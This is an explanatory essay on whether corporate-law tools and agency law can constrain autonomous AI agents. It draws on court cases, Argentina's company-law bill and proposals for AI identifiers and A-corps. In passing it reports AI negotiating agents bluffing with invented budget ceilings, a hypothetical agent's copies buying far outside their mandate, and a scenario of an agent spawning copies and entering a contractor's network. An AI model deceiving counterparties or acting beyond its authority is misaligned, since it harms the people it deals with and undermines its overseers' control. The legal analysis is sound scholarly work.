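# Could the legal tools that bound corporate purpose constrain autonomous AI agents?

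## How the law bounds companies, and what an AI agent is in law

A company is an artificial person. It can own property, borrow money and sue in its own name, but it acts only through the people who work for it. Legislators and judges have developed several ways to constrain companies, mainly the ultra vires doctrine, fiduciary duties, licensing, veil piercing and charter revocation.

AI agents now pose a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision. People and companies have begun to use AI agents to buy, sell and pay for things. Whether legal tools made for companies could also bind AI agents depends on the tool, and on how much the agents' speed, the ease of copying them and the difficulty of discerning their reasons would hinder its use.

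### The company as an artificial person

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), an essay for an advocacy group that opposes personhood for AI, traces the modern company's status to the Dutch East India Company in 1602. A merchant with a grievance could sue the company instead of pursuing its investors one by one. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe the same advantage, that the corporation gave courts a registered name with identifiable assets behind it.

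This kind of legal person is hard to control. A court can't jail a company, which acts only through others, such as the directors who make its decisions and the employees who sign its contracts and ship its goods. A company can also continue after its founders die or sell it. Lawmakers therefore had to find other ways to restrain companies, which can hold money and do harm.

Much of that description fits an AI agent. A court can't jail it either, and it may keep running long after the person who set it up has stopped paying attention. The two are less alike in how they act. A company acts through people, whom a court can question, fine and imprison. Some person usually carried out each step and can testify about it. Brakel goes further and says that every decision of a corporation leads back to an identifiable human director, which is doubtful for large companies, where it can be hard to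 find out who decided something. An AI agent can go from a goal to a finished purchase with no person involved in between. It also has no property in its own name, which is what makes a company worth suing.

Two features of companies, limited liability and the purpose clause, recur below. Limited liability means that owners lose no more than they put in. If someone puts $10,000 into a company that fails with no assets and debts of $50,000, the owner loses the $10,000 and the creditors lose the $50,000. This makes people willing to invest in businesses they do not run, but it shifts part of the risk to those who trade with the businesses. The purpose clause is the part of a company's founding document that sets out what business it may do, such as running a ferry. Many modern companies write "any lawful business" instead, which forbids very little.

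### The five tools and when they act

Licensing applies earliest, before a business serves its first customer. A government agency decides who may enter a trade such as banking or insurance, and on what conditions. If the business later breaks those conditions, the agency can suspend or withdraw the licence.

Under the ultra vires doctrine (Latin for "beyond the powers"), an individual act outside a company's stated purpose or powers is invalid. The limit exists from the company's founding, but a judge applies it only after somebody objects, often once the deal is done. Modern statutes have left the doctrine with little force against outsiders.

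Fiduciary duties apply while the company is trading. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put another's interests first and act with care on their behalf. Directors owe this duty to their company, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them a reason to consider decisions carefully before making them.

Veil piercing comes after the harm, when a company cannot pay its debts. A court makes the owners pay them despite limited liability, for instance because they treated the company's bank account as their own. Charter revocation, in which the state ends the company's legal existence, also comes after the harm. It does little for people who have already lost money and mainly serves to prevent further losses.

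Only licensing works mainly before trading starts. The other four depend on a director, creditor or state official having time to react, and companies have mostly acted slowly enough to allow that.

### What AI agents do in markets

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system built around a language model, a program that produces text. Additional software lets the model break a large task into smaller ones, store and retrieve information, and use external websites and programs. Through these sites and programs, an agent with a customer's login details can place an order and pay for it.

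In late 2026, little shopping is done this way. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, and the rest have some reason for caution. In the autumn, Visa had 22 AI agents make 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and just 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

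Still, the growth is steep. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) covers only orders that an AI agent completes itself, from finding the product to paying for it. Between November 26 and 30, 2026, such orders on the company's network of merchants were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The multiple is so large mostly because there were few such orders a year earlier, and Forter has a commercial interest in the trend. The average order value is perhaps more informative. It was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, so people are not using AI agents only for small purchases. Payment is getting easier, too. In November OpenAI introduced a "Wallet", which, Wahba reports, connects to the big card networks and lets AI agents pay within limits that the customer sets.

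Businesses can delegate much more than shopping to AI agents. In April 2026 Meow Technologies, a San Francisco start-up, announced a platform on which an AI agent can form a company, obtain its tax number, open a business bank account, issue cards and send payments. The Miami Herald reports that all of this takes one typed instruction. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* explains that the card networks' schemes are narrower because none of them lets an AI agent create and run the account itself.

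At least one AI agent already runs a shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Andon Labs, a safety start-up, asked an agent named Luna to set up a profitable shop, and provided a budget of $100,000, a company card and a connection to the internet. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. Andon Labs also uses AI agents in its other ventures, where, according to Fortune (2026), a lead agent has others under it for procurement, logistics and customer messages.

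Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The case shows how much of a business an owner can now delegate, but it is weak evidence about how unsupervised AI agents behave, because it involves one shop monitored by a company that studies such failures.

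### The legal status of an AI agent

Andon Labs signed the lease for the shop and formally employs the people who work there. Luna could have done neither in its own name, because lawyers generally treat AI agents as things that legal persons use. An AI agent cannot own property, make its own contracts or be a defendant. The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt reports an apparent consensus behind that position, though with dissenters, and notes that the institute qualified it with the words "at present".

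Brakel also describes AI systems as tools under current law, but says the companies creating them are "on the hook" for what goes wrong, whereas the institute places responsibility on whoever uses the program. The developer (the company that trains the model) and the deployer (the company or person that puts an AI agent to work) often don't know each other. Calling an AI agent a tool means that it isn't responsible for its own actions, but doesn't establish whether the developer or the deployer is.

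The label also fits badly with what AI agents do. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a start-up founder who uses AI agents instead of hiring a first team of employees. One agent collects market data from websites and may have broken their terms of service. Another searches patent databases for prototype ideas and may have infringed somebody's intellectual property. A third writes forecasts for investors and may have produced a fraudulent misrepresentation. If a person had done these things, a lawyer would know how to begin the legal analysis. Kolt calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law because their conduct either complies with legal rules or breaks them, whatever their formal status. Whether they should become legal persons is a separate and heated dispute.

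### Speed, copying and opacity

Three properties of AI agents make trouble for rules written with human beings in mind.

Speed means acting faster than people can respond. An owner who checks the company's bank account every evening can adequately supervise a human buyer who places five orders a day, but not software that can place several hundred in a morning. In a 1960 passage that Kolt quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, its makers have to get its purpose right before they start it.

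An AI agent can be copied, with each copy running as a separate instance. Suppose a company lets its buyer spend up to $5,000 on a deal. If the buyer is one person, the rule also roughly limits the company's daily spending, because one person can only close so many deals. A thousand copies could close so many that the rule would put no meaningful limit on daily spending. Copying also makes it harder to tell who did what. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, dozens of copies may work on one task, each can diverge from the others, and some exist for only a few seconds. A court would have to decide whether to count them as one actor or many.

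Opacity means having reasons that outsiders cannot read. When a human buyer makes a bizarre purchase, a judge can hear the buyer's explanation, look at the emails and decide whether to believe it. The model inside an AI agent is an enormous set of numbers, and researchers cannot yet reliably work out from them why the agent bought one thing rather than another. The agent will give a fluent explanation if asked, but it may not match what produced the purchase. Logs are better evidence, but they mainly show what the agent did and much less about why.

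### The reseller case

This hypothetical example combines the three properties. An owner puts $100,000 into a limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form. The company resells household electronics under its purpose clause. The owner has an AI agent run the business and limits it to $5,000 per deal.

In one hour, 40 copies of the AI agent together make 600 purchases of concert tickets on credit, each for $1,500. The tickets turn out to be worthless. The company owes the sellers $900,000 but has only $100,000.

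Every purchase is well under the $5,000 limit but outside the purpose clause. If the copies share the work evenly, each makes 15 purchases, or one every four minutes, which a person with a web browser could manage. Each runs up $22,500 of debt, which would not have made the company insolvent on its own. Together, the copies buy something every six seconds. At a steady pace, the company owes more than it owns after the 67th purchase, less than seven minutes in, which could happen while the owner is on a short break.

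A small company can build up this much debt because each seller who allows $1,500 of credit sees a modest order from a business that has $100,000, and may have no way of seeing the other 599 orders. If the sellers divide the company's money in proportion to what it owes them, they get about 11 cents on the dollar and lose the remaining $800,000. Limited liability caps the owner's loss at the original $100,000.

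The example resembles one in Kolt, where a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt borrowed the task from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and now head of Microsoft AI, who proposed it in 2023 as a test of what AI can do. Kolt uses it to ask what such an instruction leaves open: whether the AI agent may use any platform to make the profit, when it must report back or ask for consent, whether it may pass work to other AI agents, and who is liable for any harm. The owner in the reseller case settled some of this in advance by choosing a line of business and a spending limit, but neither choice prevented any of the 600 purchases.

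## Tying an AI agent's acts to a person or company

The ticket sellers in the reseller case cannot sue the 40 copies that placed the orders. To recover anything, they need a court to treat the 600 purchases as the acts of a legal person, most obviously the company. Every tool in company law must be applied to a legal person. For example, a regulator can't suspend a licence without knowing who holds it.

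Agency law covers people who act through other people. Many writers on AI agents start with it, if only to explain why it doesn't quite fit.

### How one person binds another

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency in law as a relationship between two persons. It arises when one person, the principal, indicates that another, the agent, should act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. If a shop owner asks a friend to buy stock at an auction and the friend agrees, the friend can make the owner a party to a contract with the auctioneer.

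How far this power goes depends on the friend's authority. An agent in law has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. If the owner told the friend to buy two televisions, the friend has no actual authority to buy a boat.

Apparent authority protects the other side of the deal. It exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that someone may act for the principal. Suppose the owner introduced the friend to the auctioneer as the shop's buyer, but privately set a limit of $500. A winning bid of $700 still binds the shop, because the auctioneer couldn't have known about the limit. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the owner falls out with the friend and doesn't tell the auctioneer, the shop may have to pay for the friend's next purchase too.

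A person who knows that others mistakenly believe a deal is being made on his or her behalf, and who takes no reasonable steps to correct them, may also have to compensate those who relied on the belief. This rule depends on the person having time to find out. In the reseller case, the copies could finish all 600 purchases before the owner heard of the first.

A principal who learns of an unauthorised purchase can ratify it by accepting it afterwards, and the law then treats the purchase as authorised from the start. Keeping the goods and reselling them can count as acceptance. The principal has to accept or reject each transaction as a whole, which works well enough for one large deal. But when an AI agent makes hundreds of small ones, the owner could accept those that turned out well and disown the rest. Apparent authority limits this, because where the agent had it, the contract already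 binds the company and the owner can't disown it.

Under agency law, an agent may delegate part of its work to a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. The subagent then acts for both the original principal and the appointing agent, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

An AI agent that shops for its user isn't an agent under the Restatement, though it seems to match this description closely. Section 1.01 requires both parties to be persons, and under section 1.04 a program is only an instrument. An AI agent can't give legally meaningful consent to act for anyone.

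The test for actual authority is also hard to apply, because it depends on what the agent in law reasonably believed. A judge has no reliable way to find out what one of the 40 copies believed, or whether it believed anything. The nearest substitute is to ask what a sensible human manager would have understood from the same instructions. A manager put in charge of reselling household electronics would probably not have thought they had authority to buy $900,000 of concert tickets.

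The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* considers whether an AI agent could be a subagent of the company that provides it. Its example is LitAI, an invented literary agency whose AI agents pitch new authors' books to publishers. A human subagent would be personally liable to the author and would have to put the author's interests above LitAI's, but the AI agent has no assets, and LitAI's instructions override the author's. The paper concludes that LitAI itself has to be the legal agent and take full responsibility for its software. In another example, a traveller asks an airline's own AI agent to book a cheap flight. Even if the software is helpful, the traveller is only a customer, the third party in the deal.

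In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) instead use agency law to identify problems that engineers should solve, such as rogue purchases and unclear authority. They would not apply its rules directly to software. Part of their solution is to build controls into APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another. An AI agent can't exceed a spending limit if the payment system's API rejects the order, whereas a human buyer might ignore the limit and risk dismissal. Such controls are sensible as prevention, but a court would still have to decide who pays when nobody built the control or when it failed.

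### Contracts that no human has read

US law let software make contracts long before current AI agents existed. Most states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under Minnesota's version, *Minnesota Statutes, Sec. 325L.14* (2025), two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The term refers to software that acts without human review, not to agents in the legal sense. A merchant's website and a customer's AI agent can therefore make a contract without anyone being aware of it at the time. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a person.

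Tying an AI agent's contracts to the person who uses it has some basis in older law. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* cites *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later insisted that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts judge contractual intention by outward behaviour, so the software doesn't need a mind. The intention comes from the person who decided to use it for transactions.

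The statutes leave open how much the software may commit its user to. Gervais and Nay think a contract is valid if the user authorised the software and the software stayed within that authorisation, so a court asks much the same questions about authority as it would about a human buyer.

In the reseller case, the sellers have a good argument. The owner equipped the AI agent to buy in the company's name, and a seller who received one order for $1,500 had little reason to doubt it. Electronics companies sometimes buy concert tickets, perhaps to entertain clients. The private limit of $5,000 per deal doesn't help the company, and no order exceeded it anyway. The argument would be weaker for a seller who took 50 of the orders within the hour, extending $75,000 of credit to a small electronics business. Still, the company would probably owe most of the $900,000.

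### User, deployer or developer

Agency rules identify the company as the buyer. They don't settle who should bear the loss in the end, especially when the company did not build the AI agent and could not have predicted what it did.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), want to avoid asking what the software intended. In a passage Gervais and Nay quote, they explain that the law can deal with entities that have no intentions by ascribing an intention to them or by holding people to a standard of behaviour, usually that of a reasonable person. Under the second approach, a judge would ask whether the owner of the reseller company took reasonable precautions. The owner capped each deal but let 40 copies run with no cap on their total spending, which looks careless. The judge could conclude this without understanding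 why the copies bought tickets, so it matters much less that the software is opaque. Reasonableness is harder to judge when few businesses have used such software for long and there is no settled practice to compare the owner's conduct with.

Gervais and Nay think existing doctrine can handle AI agents that surprise their users. To show how far such surprises go, they gave two AI agents general goals but no contract template and ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. All 100 ended in agreement. The contracts included terms nobody had specified, and the agents bluffed, for instance by inventing budget ceilings.

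If a human negotiator with authority had bluffed like this, the principal would generally have been legally responsible. Gervais and Nay would treat the user of an AI agent the same way. They would also extend to AI agents the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. The agent's standing instructions would define its work, so broader instructions would expose the user to more risk.

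They justify this partly by arguing that users often understand their own systems better than the other side does. That is plausible for a bank that has spent a year testing its purchasing software, but much less so for somebody who installed a shopping assistant last week and uses it to buy from Amazon.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law misses the developer's part in such a purchase. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they exert a persistent and largely hidden influence on an AI agent even while it supposedly acts for the user. *Agents Aren’t Agents* divides this influence into layers. One company trains the model, another may host it and write its standing instructions, a third may add its own prompts and tools, and the user's request comes last. If a developer told a shopping assistant to favour certain merchants, a customer might pay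 for a purchase the developer had steered, without ever seeing the instruction. Lee would adapt agency law, rather than abandon it, to address this influence.

The two positions can be reconciled. It makes sense for the company to pay the ticket sellers, because they can identify the company but have no way of examining the model. Lee's argument matters most in the separate dispute over whether the company can then recover the money from the developer. The company would have a strong case if the developer had trained or instructed the AI agent to favour tickets, but a weak one if the developer had supplied a sound general-purpose model and the owner had left it running without a total limit. In practice, the contract between the company and the developer may decide the matter, since providers often cap their liability in their terms of service.

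### What courts have decided

Few cases directly address who is responsible for an AI agent's acts. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Some businesses honour what their AI tools tell customers without waiting for a ruling. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who did so after the company's tools quoted the wrong prices.

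In the most important American decision so far, on March 9, 2026, a district judge sided with Amazon and barred Perplexity's AI assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. The assistant is an optional part of Comet, a browser made by Perplexity, an AI company, and can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had previously applied this area of law to AI agents.

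The judge relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. Power Ventures kept causing messages to be sent within Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. It lost even though its users had agreed to this.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) concluded that, on these facts, it was the user who accessed Amazon. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which Smith read to mean a person, and he considered the assistant a tool. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers. Smith added that the court in the Power Ventures case had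 assumed that the company gained access without examining the point.

Smith also worried that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping. The statute is mainly criminal, and judges read ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the defendant.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless". On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The assistant can therefore keep shopping at Amazon while the lawsuit returns to the district court.

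The decision is narrow. It concerns the meaning of "access" in two anti-hacking statutes, the federal one and its Californian counterpart. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and whether the result would change if Perplexity had more control over the assistant. Amazon can still restrict AI agents through the terms that its customers accept. But the court treated the visit as the user's even though it knew that the developer's servers were guiding the assistant at every step. Treating the visit this way favors developers, because in a dispute over a bad purchase it would tend to leave their customers responsible for the cost.

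Tort law offers a more direct way to hold developers liable. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so people suing over it usually had to prove that somebody had been negligent. Gervais and Nay write that judges have begun to ask whether an AI system was a badly designed product, in recent cases including a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. This may not help the ticket sellers much, because product liability law generally doesn't compensate people who have lost only money.

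### Which human, and which AI agent?

So far it has been clear whose AI agent made the purchase. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect such clear cases to become much less common. In their imagined example, set in 2030, a man lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a group of small open-source models. His smart speaker and an outside mapping service also take part. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody will admit to running the copy named in the logs, and the small models no longer exist.

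Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. One part, which they call "thin" identity, is connecting an AI agent's action to the human behind it. "Know your customer" rules similarly require banks to establish who is behind an account. Connecting an agent to a person is hard partly because records are missing, but people will also have reasons to hide. Even a careful user would prefer that nobody could trace an AI agent's mistakes, and starting another copy of an agent is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

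"Thick" identity means working out what counts as a distinct AI agent, so that the law can penalize the right one. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law has to tell the twins apart. But if each is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly take the punishment while Betty carries on, and the law has to treat them as one. Whether copies of an AI agent should count as one agent or several likewise depends on whether they share goals.

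The law may need to penalise an AI agent itself because the human who could be sued may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and may have done nothing careless. Arbel and colleagues compare the agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. It would be odd if the law could penalise only Walmart, when the employee was the one who knew about the plan and could most easily have abandoned it. They argue that AI agents would also respond to penalties, because the agents pursue goals and change course when an obstacle makes one route harder.

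That may be true of an AI agent that knows about a penalty and has something to lose. But a judgment two years later would probably not deter a copy that exists for ten seconds. Something longer-lived would have to hold the money and bear the loss. Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp for this purpose. It is a company owned by named humans and run by AI agents, and it acts only through digital keys.

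Gervais and Nay think AI systems need not be made legal persons and would keep responsibility with humans and their companies. Whether thin identity is enough depends largely on how often an AI agent causes harm that no human could have prevented with reasonable precautions. With the shopping software of 2026, somebody could usually have set a lower spending limit, so thin identity should be enough for most cases. Thick identity will matter more if AI agents come to run businesses for months with nobody watching.

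### IDs and registration

The Amazon dispute involved a very simple form of ID. Browsers send websites a line of text called a user-agent string, which Perplexity could have used to tell Amazon that the assistant was active. It chose not to because Amazon could then have blocked the assistant. Such a label records very little, and it fails whenever the company responsible for attaching it benefits from leaving it off.

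*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, linked to information that others could look up before dealing with it, such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. The deployer would supply much of this information. A merchant could refuse to trade with an AI agent that had no ID, but merchants would have to be willing to turn away business. A fraudster might also copy a respectable company's ID unless there was a secure way to verify it. Arbel and colleagues consider the proposal a possible answer to thin identity but not to thick identity. An ID for every copy doesn't establish which copies are working together.

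*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes registering AI agents, much as companies are registered, at one of three levels. Basic registration assigns the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records defined attributes and, to encourage voluntary registration, offers legal protections, including limited liability. Full registration also requires an agreed way of resolving disputes and a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed amount if something goes wrong.

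Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain, a shared database whose past entries are very hard to alter. This protects an entry against later tampering but can't show that it was true when it was made. Whoever provides the bond is most likely to check, because they stand to lose money if the AI agent is badly run. That is an advantage over an ID alone, though it applies only at the top level. The people with most to hide may not register at all, and Arbel and colleagues think that voluntary adoption of their own scheme would fall short. They suggest requiring it for access to things that AI agents need, such as computing power or the US market.

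Neither proposal would have helped the ticket sellers much. They already know the reseller company placed the orders, so thin identity is not their problem. An ID for each of the 40 copies would help an investigator find out whether one copy started buying tickets and the others followed. A $50,000 bond would raise the sellers' recovery from about 11 cents to 17 cents on the dollar.

The sellers needed to know how much the company had already promised to pay others. They could learn this from a register only if every seller reported each credit sale within seconds and the register added up the debts by company. If it kept a separate total for each copy of the AI agent, none of the totals would look alarming.

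## Choosing the legal form in which an AI agent acts

The ticket sellers in the reseller case lose $800,000 because the owner formed an LLC. If the same person had run the business without a company, the sellers could have pursued the owner's savings and home for the full $900,000. The AI agent would have bought the same tickets either way. Whoever picks the legal form therefore largely decides who bears the loss, usually before the AI agent has bought anything.

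The options range from treating the AI agent as part of its owner's equipment to designing a new kind of company around it. People often discuss these options as "AI personhood", which is confusing because in the proposals below the legal person is a company and the AI agent only runs it. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, follows the legal theorist Visa Kurki in treating personhood as a bundle of separate rights, duties and capacities. For example, a legislature could let something hold money and be sued without letting it vote.

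### A tool of its owner

Continuing to treat the AI agent as a tool needs no new statute, and it gives anyone the agent harms somebody to sue. An owner who could lose a house also has a strong reason to set a total spending limit, the precaution missing in the reseller case.

Even with unlimited liability, creditors can recover only what the owner has. Suppose the owner had $30,000 in savings besides the $100,000 in the business. The sellers would recover about 14 cents on the dollar instead of 11, and the owner would be ruined. People with assets to lose might then decide not to use AI agents in business, leaving only people without assets to use them.

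Brensing instead objects that holding the owner responsible becomes a formality as AI systems come to set their own intermediate goals and plan over long periods, because the owner made none of the decisions. That may well be true of AI agents that run a business for years, but not of the reseller case, where the owner decided to leave out a total limit.

### An LLC with nobody in it

Most business owners want to protect their personal assets from business debts, so an AI agent will often work for a company. If a human owns the LLC and an AI agent does the work, the legal form raises few new questions. In 2016 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American statutes already allow an AI system to control an LLC that has no human members.

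A human founder forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement, the contract that sets out how an LLC makes its decisions. The agreement requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company with no members but still bound by the agreement. The program now controls a company that has legal personality, though it has none itself. As Brensing summarises the argument, this works because the rules for forming an LLC don't explicitly require human agency.

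A court might not accept this. Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that goes too long without members, so a founder might instead have two LLCs own each other. But one permissive state would be enough for the argument to work, since companies formed there can do business elsewhere.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's reading of the statutes as a warning that such an "algorithmic entity" could help people evade responsibility, hide illegal business and escape democratic control. LoPucki wanted legislators to stop algorithms from acquiring companies without adequate human oversight, but doubted they would, because states and countries compete for the fees that new companies bring.

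An empty LLC, one with no owner, would be the worst outcome for the ticket sellers. They could collect only from the company's $100,000. If the program had moved that money to another company the day before, they would have no owner to question about the transfer.

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, rules this out for corporations by requiring directors to be natural persons, meaning human beings, as Arbel and colleagues point out. The rule doesn't cover LLCs, which need not have a board. It also applies only to who holds the title, so a director who approves whatever the AI agent suggests would satisfy it. Still, it gives a court a named human being who owes the company duties, which Bayern's empty LLC does not have.

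Finding the human behind an ordinary LLC can be difficult too. According to Arbel and colleagues, the document that creates a Delaware LLC must name only a registered office and somebody to receive legal papers, and Wyoming requires little more. Brensing counts the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 federal law that required companies to report their real owners, as a partial answer to LoPucki. But the Treasury has since exempted companies created in the United States, as Arbel and colleagues note, so the law no longer does much to answer LoPucki where American LLCs are concerned.

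### Companies governed by software

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its governing rules in software, usually on a blockchain. People who hold its digital tokens may vote on proposals, and the software carries out the result, for instance by sending a payment. DAOs differ in how much they leave to votes, and some leave nearly everything to the code.

Wyoming and Tennessee by statute let a DAO register as a legal entity, and Wyoming treats one that meets its conditions as an LLC. The main attraction is limited liability. If a DAO doesn't register, a court may treat its token holders as partners who are each liable for its debts.

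These statutes are a poor fit for AI agents because they suit software whose behavior people can check in advance. Anyone who can read code can check what a DAO will do when 60% of its members vote yes, but nobody can check a language model that way. If a DAO let an AI agent decide what to buy, the readable part of its purchasing rules would amount to an instruction to buy whatever the agent chose.

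Arbel and colleagues see the DAO statutes as a useful precedent because those statutes allow secure software to replace human managers. They would leave out the blockchain, whose designers wanted to do without governments and let users stay anonymous. Those aims conflict with the needs of a state that wants to know who is behind an AI agent.

### Argentina's bill

Argentina has gone furthest towards writing AI-run companies into general company law. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that existing law requires a company to have members, who must be humans or legal persons represented by humans. A bill from the national executive would replace the whole 1972 company statute. The bill's main sponsor is Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation.

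The executive's draft of May 28, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), provides for two forms. The simpler is the automated company. Any ordinary type of company becomes one if it runs its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its founding document and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm its AI agents cause.

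The draft lets these companies operate without a workforce but not without management, so newspapers are only half right to call them companies without humans. One or more human or legal persons must administer every company, and they can't delegate the post. A legal person serving as administrator must permanently appoint one human to do the job, and is jointly liable for that human's actions. Since an AI agent is neither a human nor a legal person, it can't be the administrator. On this point the draft is much closer to Delaware's rule for directors than to Bayern's empty LLC.

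The definition is also oddly narrow, because it excludes any company with human staff. Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that an AI agent runs, would not qualify, and the reseller company would stop qualifying if it hired one person to pack boxes. Creditors mostly care about who decides what to buy, but they can't reliably learn that from the label. If a company employed a driver, its name would carry no warning even if an AI agent made every decision.

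Where the label did apply, it might help a little, because a ticket seller who saw "Automatizada" on an order could ask for payment up front. But a seller who gave credit anyway would still get 11 cents on the dollar, since the owners would keep limited liability.

The other form is a DAO. Its founding document must identify the software by its public address and a digital fingerprint, and the company must register any replacement of that software within 30 days. The DAO must have at least one human legal representative, who is named on the public register. The representative binds the DAO in acts that require human intervention, and the software can do the rest. Representatives are personally liable only for intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breaches of the law or the company's rules or instructions, so one who merely failed to notice 600 purchases in an hour might well owe nothing.

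The draft also makes the DAO's promoter, the person who sets it up, liable without limit, but only for debts incurred in creating and registering the DAO, such as a lawyer's bill. The promoter is released from these debts once the DAO is registered. If the DAO then bought $900,000 of worthless tickets, the promoter as such would not have to pay for any of them.

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee in late June. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists the main objections as liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. In August, a group of civil-society organisations attacked the bill as part of a larger package. In their statement, *El Senado de remate* (FARN, 2026), they say the company-law reform blurs who a company's real owner is.

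That criticism looks overstated for DAOs. The draft requires the software to link every token to an identified holder at all times, and a DAO that fails to do this can lose its registration. The draft also prohibits hidden partners and front men in companies generally, and imposes unlimited liability on them.

The critics have a better case on ordinary companies. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, any type of company could have a single member, and one single-member company could own another. The human owner might therefore be several companies away from the AI agent. Registrars would have only 24 hours to register a simplified company whose papers were in order, which would make companies, like AI agents, easier to multiply.

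Inspectors would also need a judge's order to examine parts of a DAO's software protected by intellectual property or trade secrecy. The public file on each company would be free to consult but would contain no financial information, so the ticket sellers could not use it to find out how much the company already owed.

The bill then stalled. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reports that the governing party revived the committee debate on August 11. By August 19 the committee was hearing specialists, who disagreed about the bill, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

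A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would modernise the 1972 law instead of replacing it. It also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title includes human responsibility, and its subjects include identifying real owners and safeguards for third parties. Argentina's legislators are therefore deciding both whether to have these forms and how much protection to attach to them.

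### The A-corp

The A-corp would be a legal person like any other company, but designed for AI agents to run. Arbel and colleagues would require it to disclose its human owners when it is formed. A sale would take effect only once the new owner is recorded publicly, much as with land sales.

The company uses cryptographic keys to control what its AI agents can do. These keys are secret codes that let software sign messages with signatures that others can check but not forge. The human owner gives a master key to an AI manager, which can then do anything the company lawfully may. The manager can issue tokens with narrower permissions to other copies of the AI. One copy might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Before dealing with a copy, a bank or seller checks its signature against a national register.

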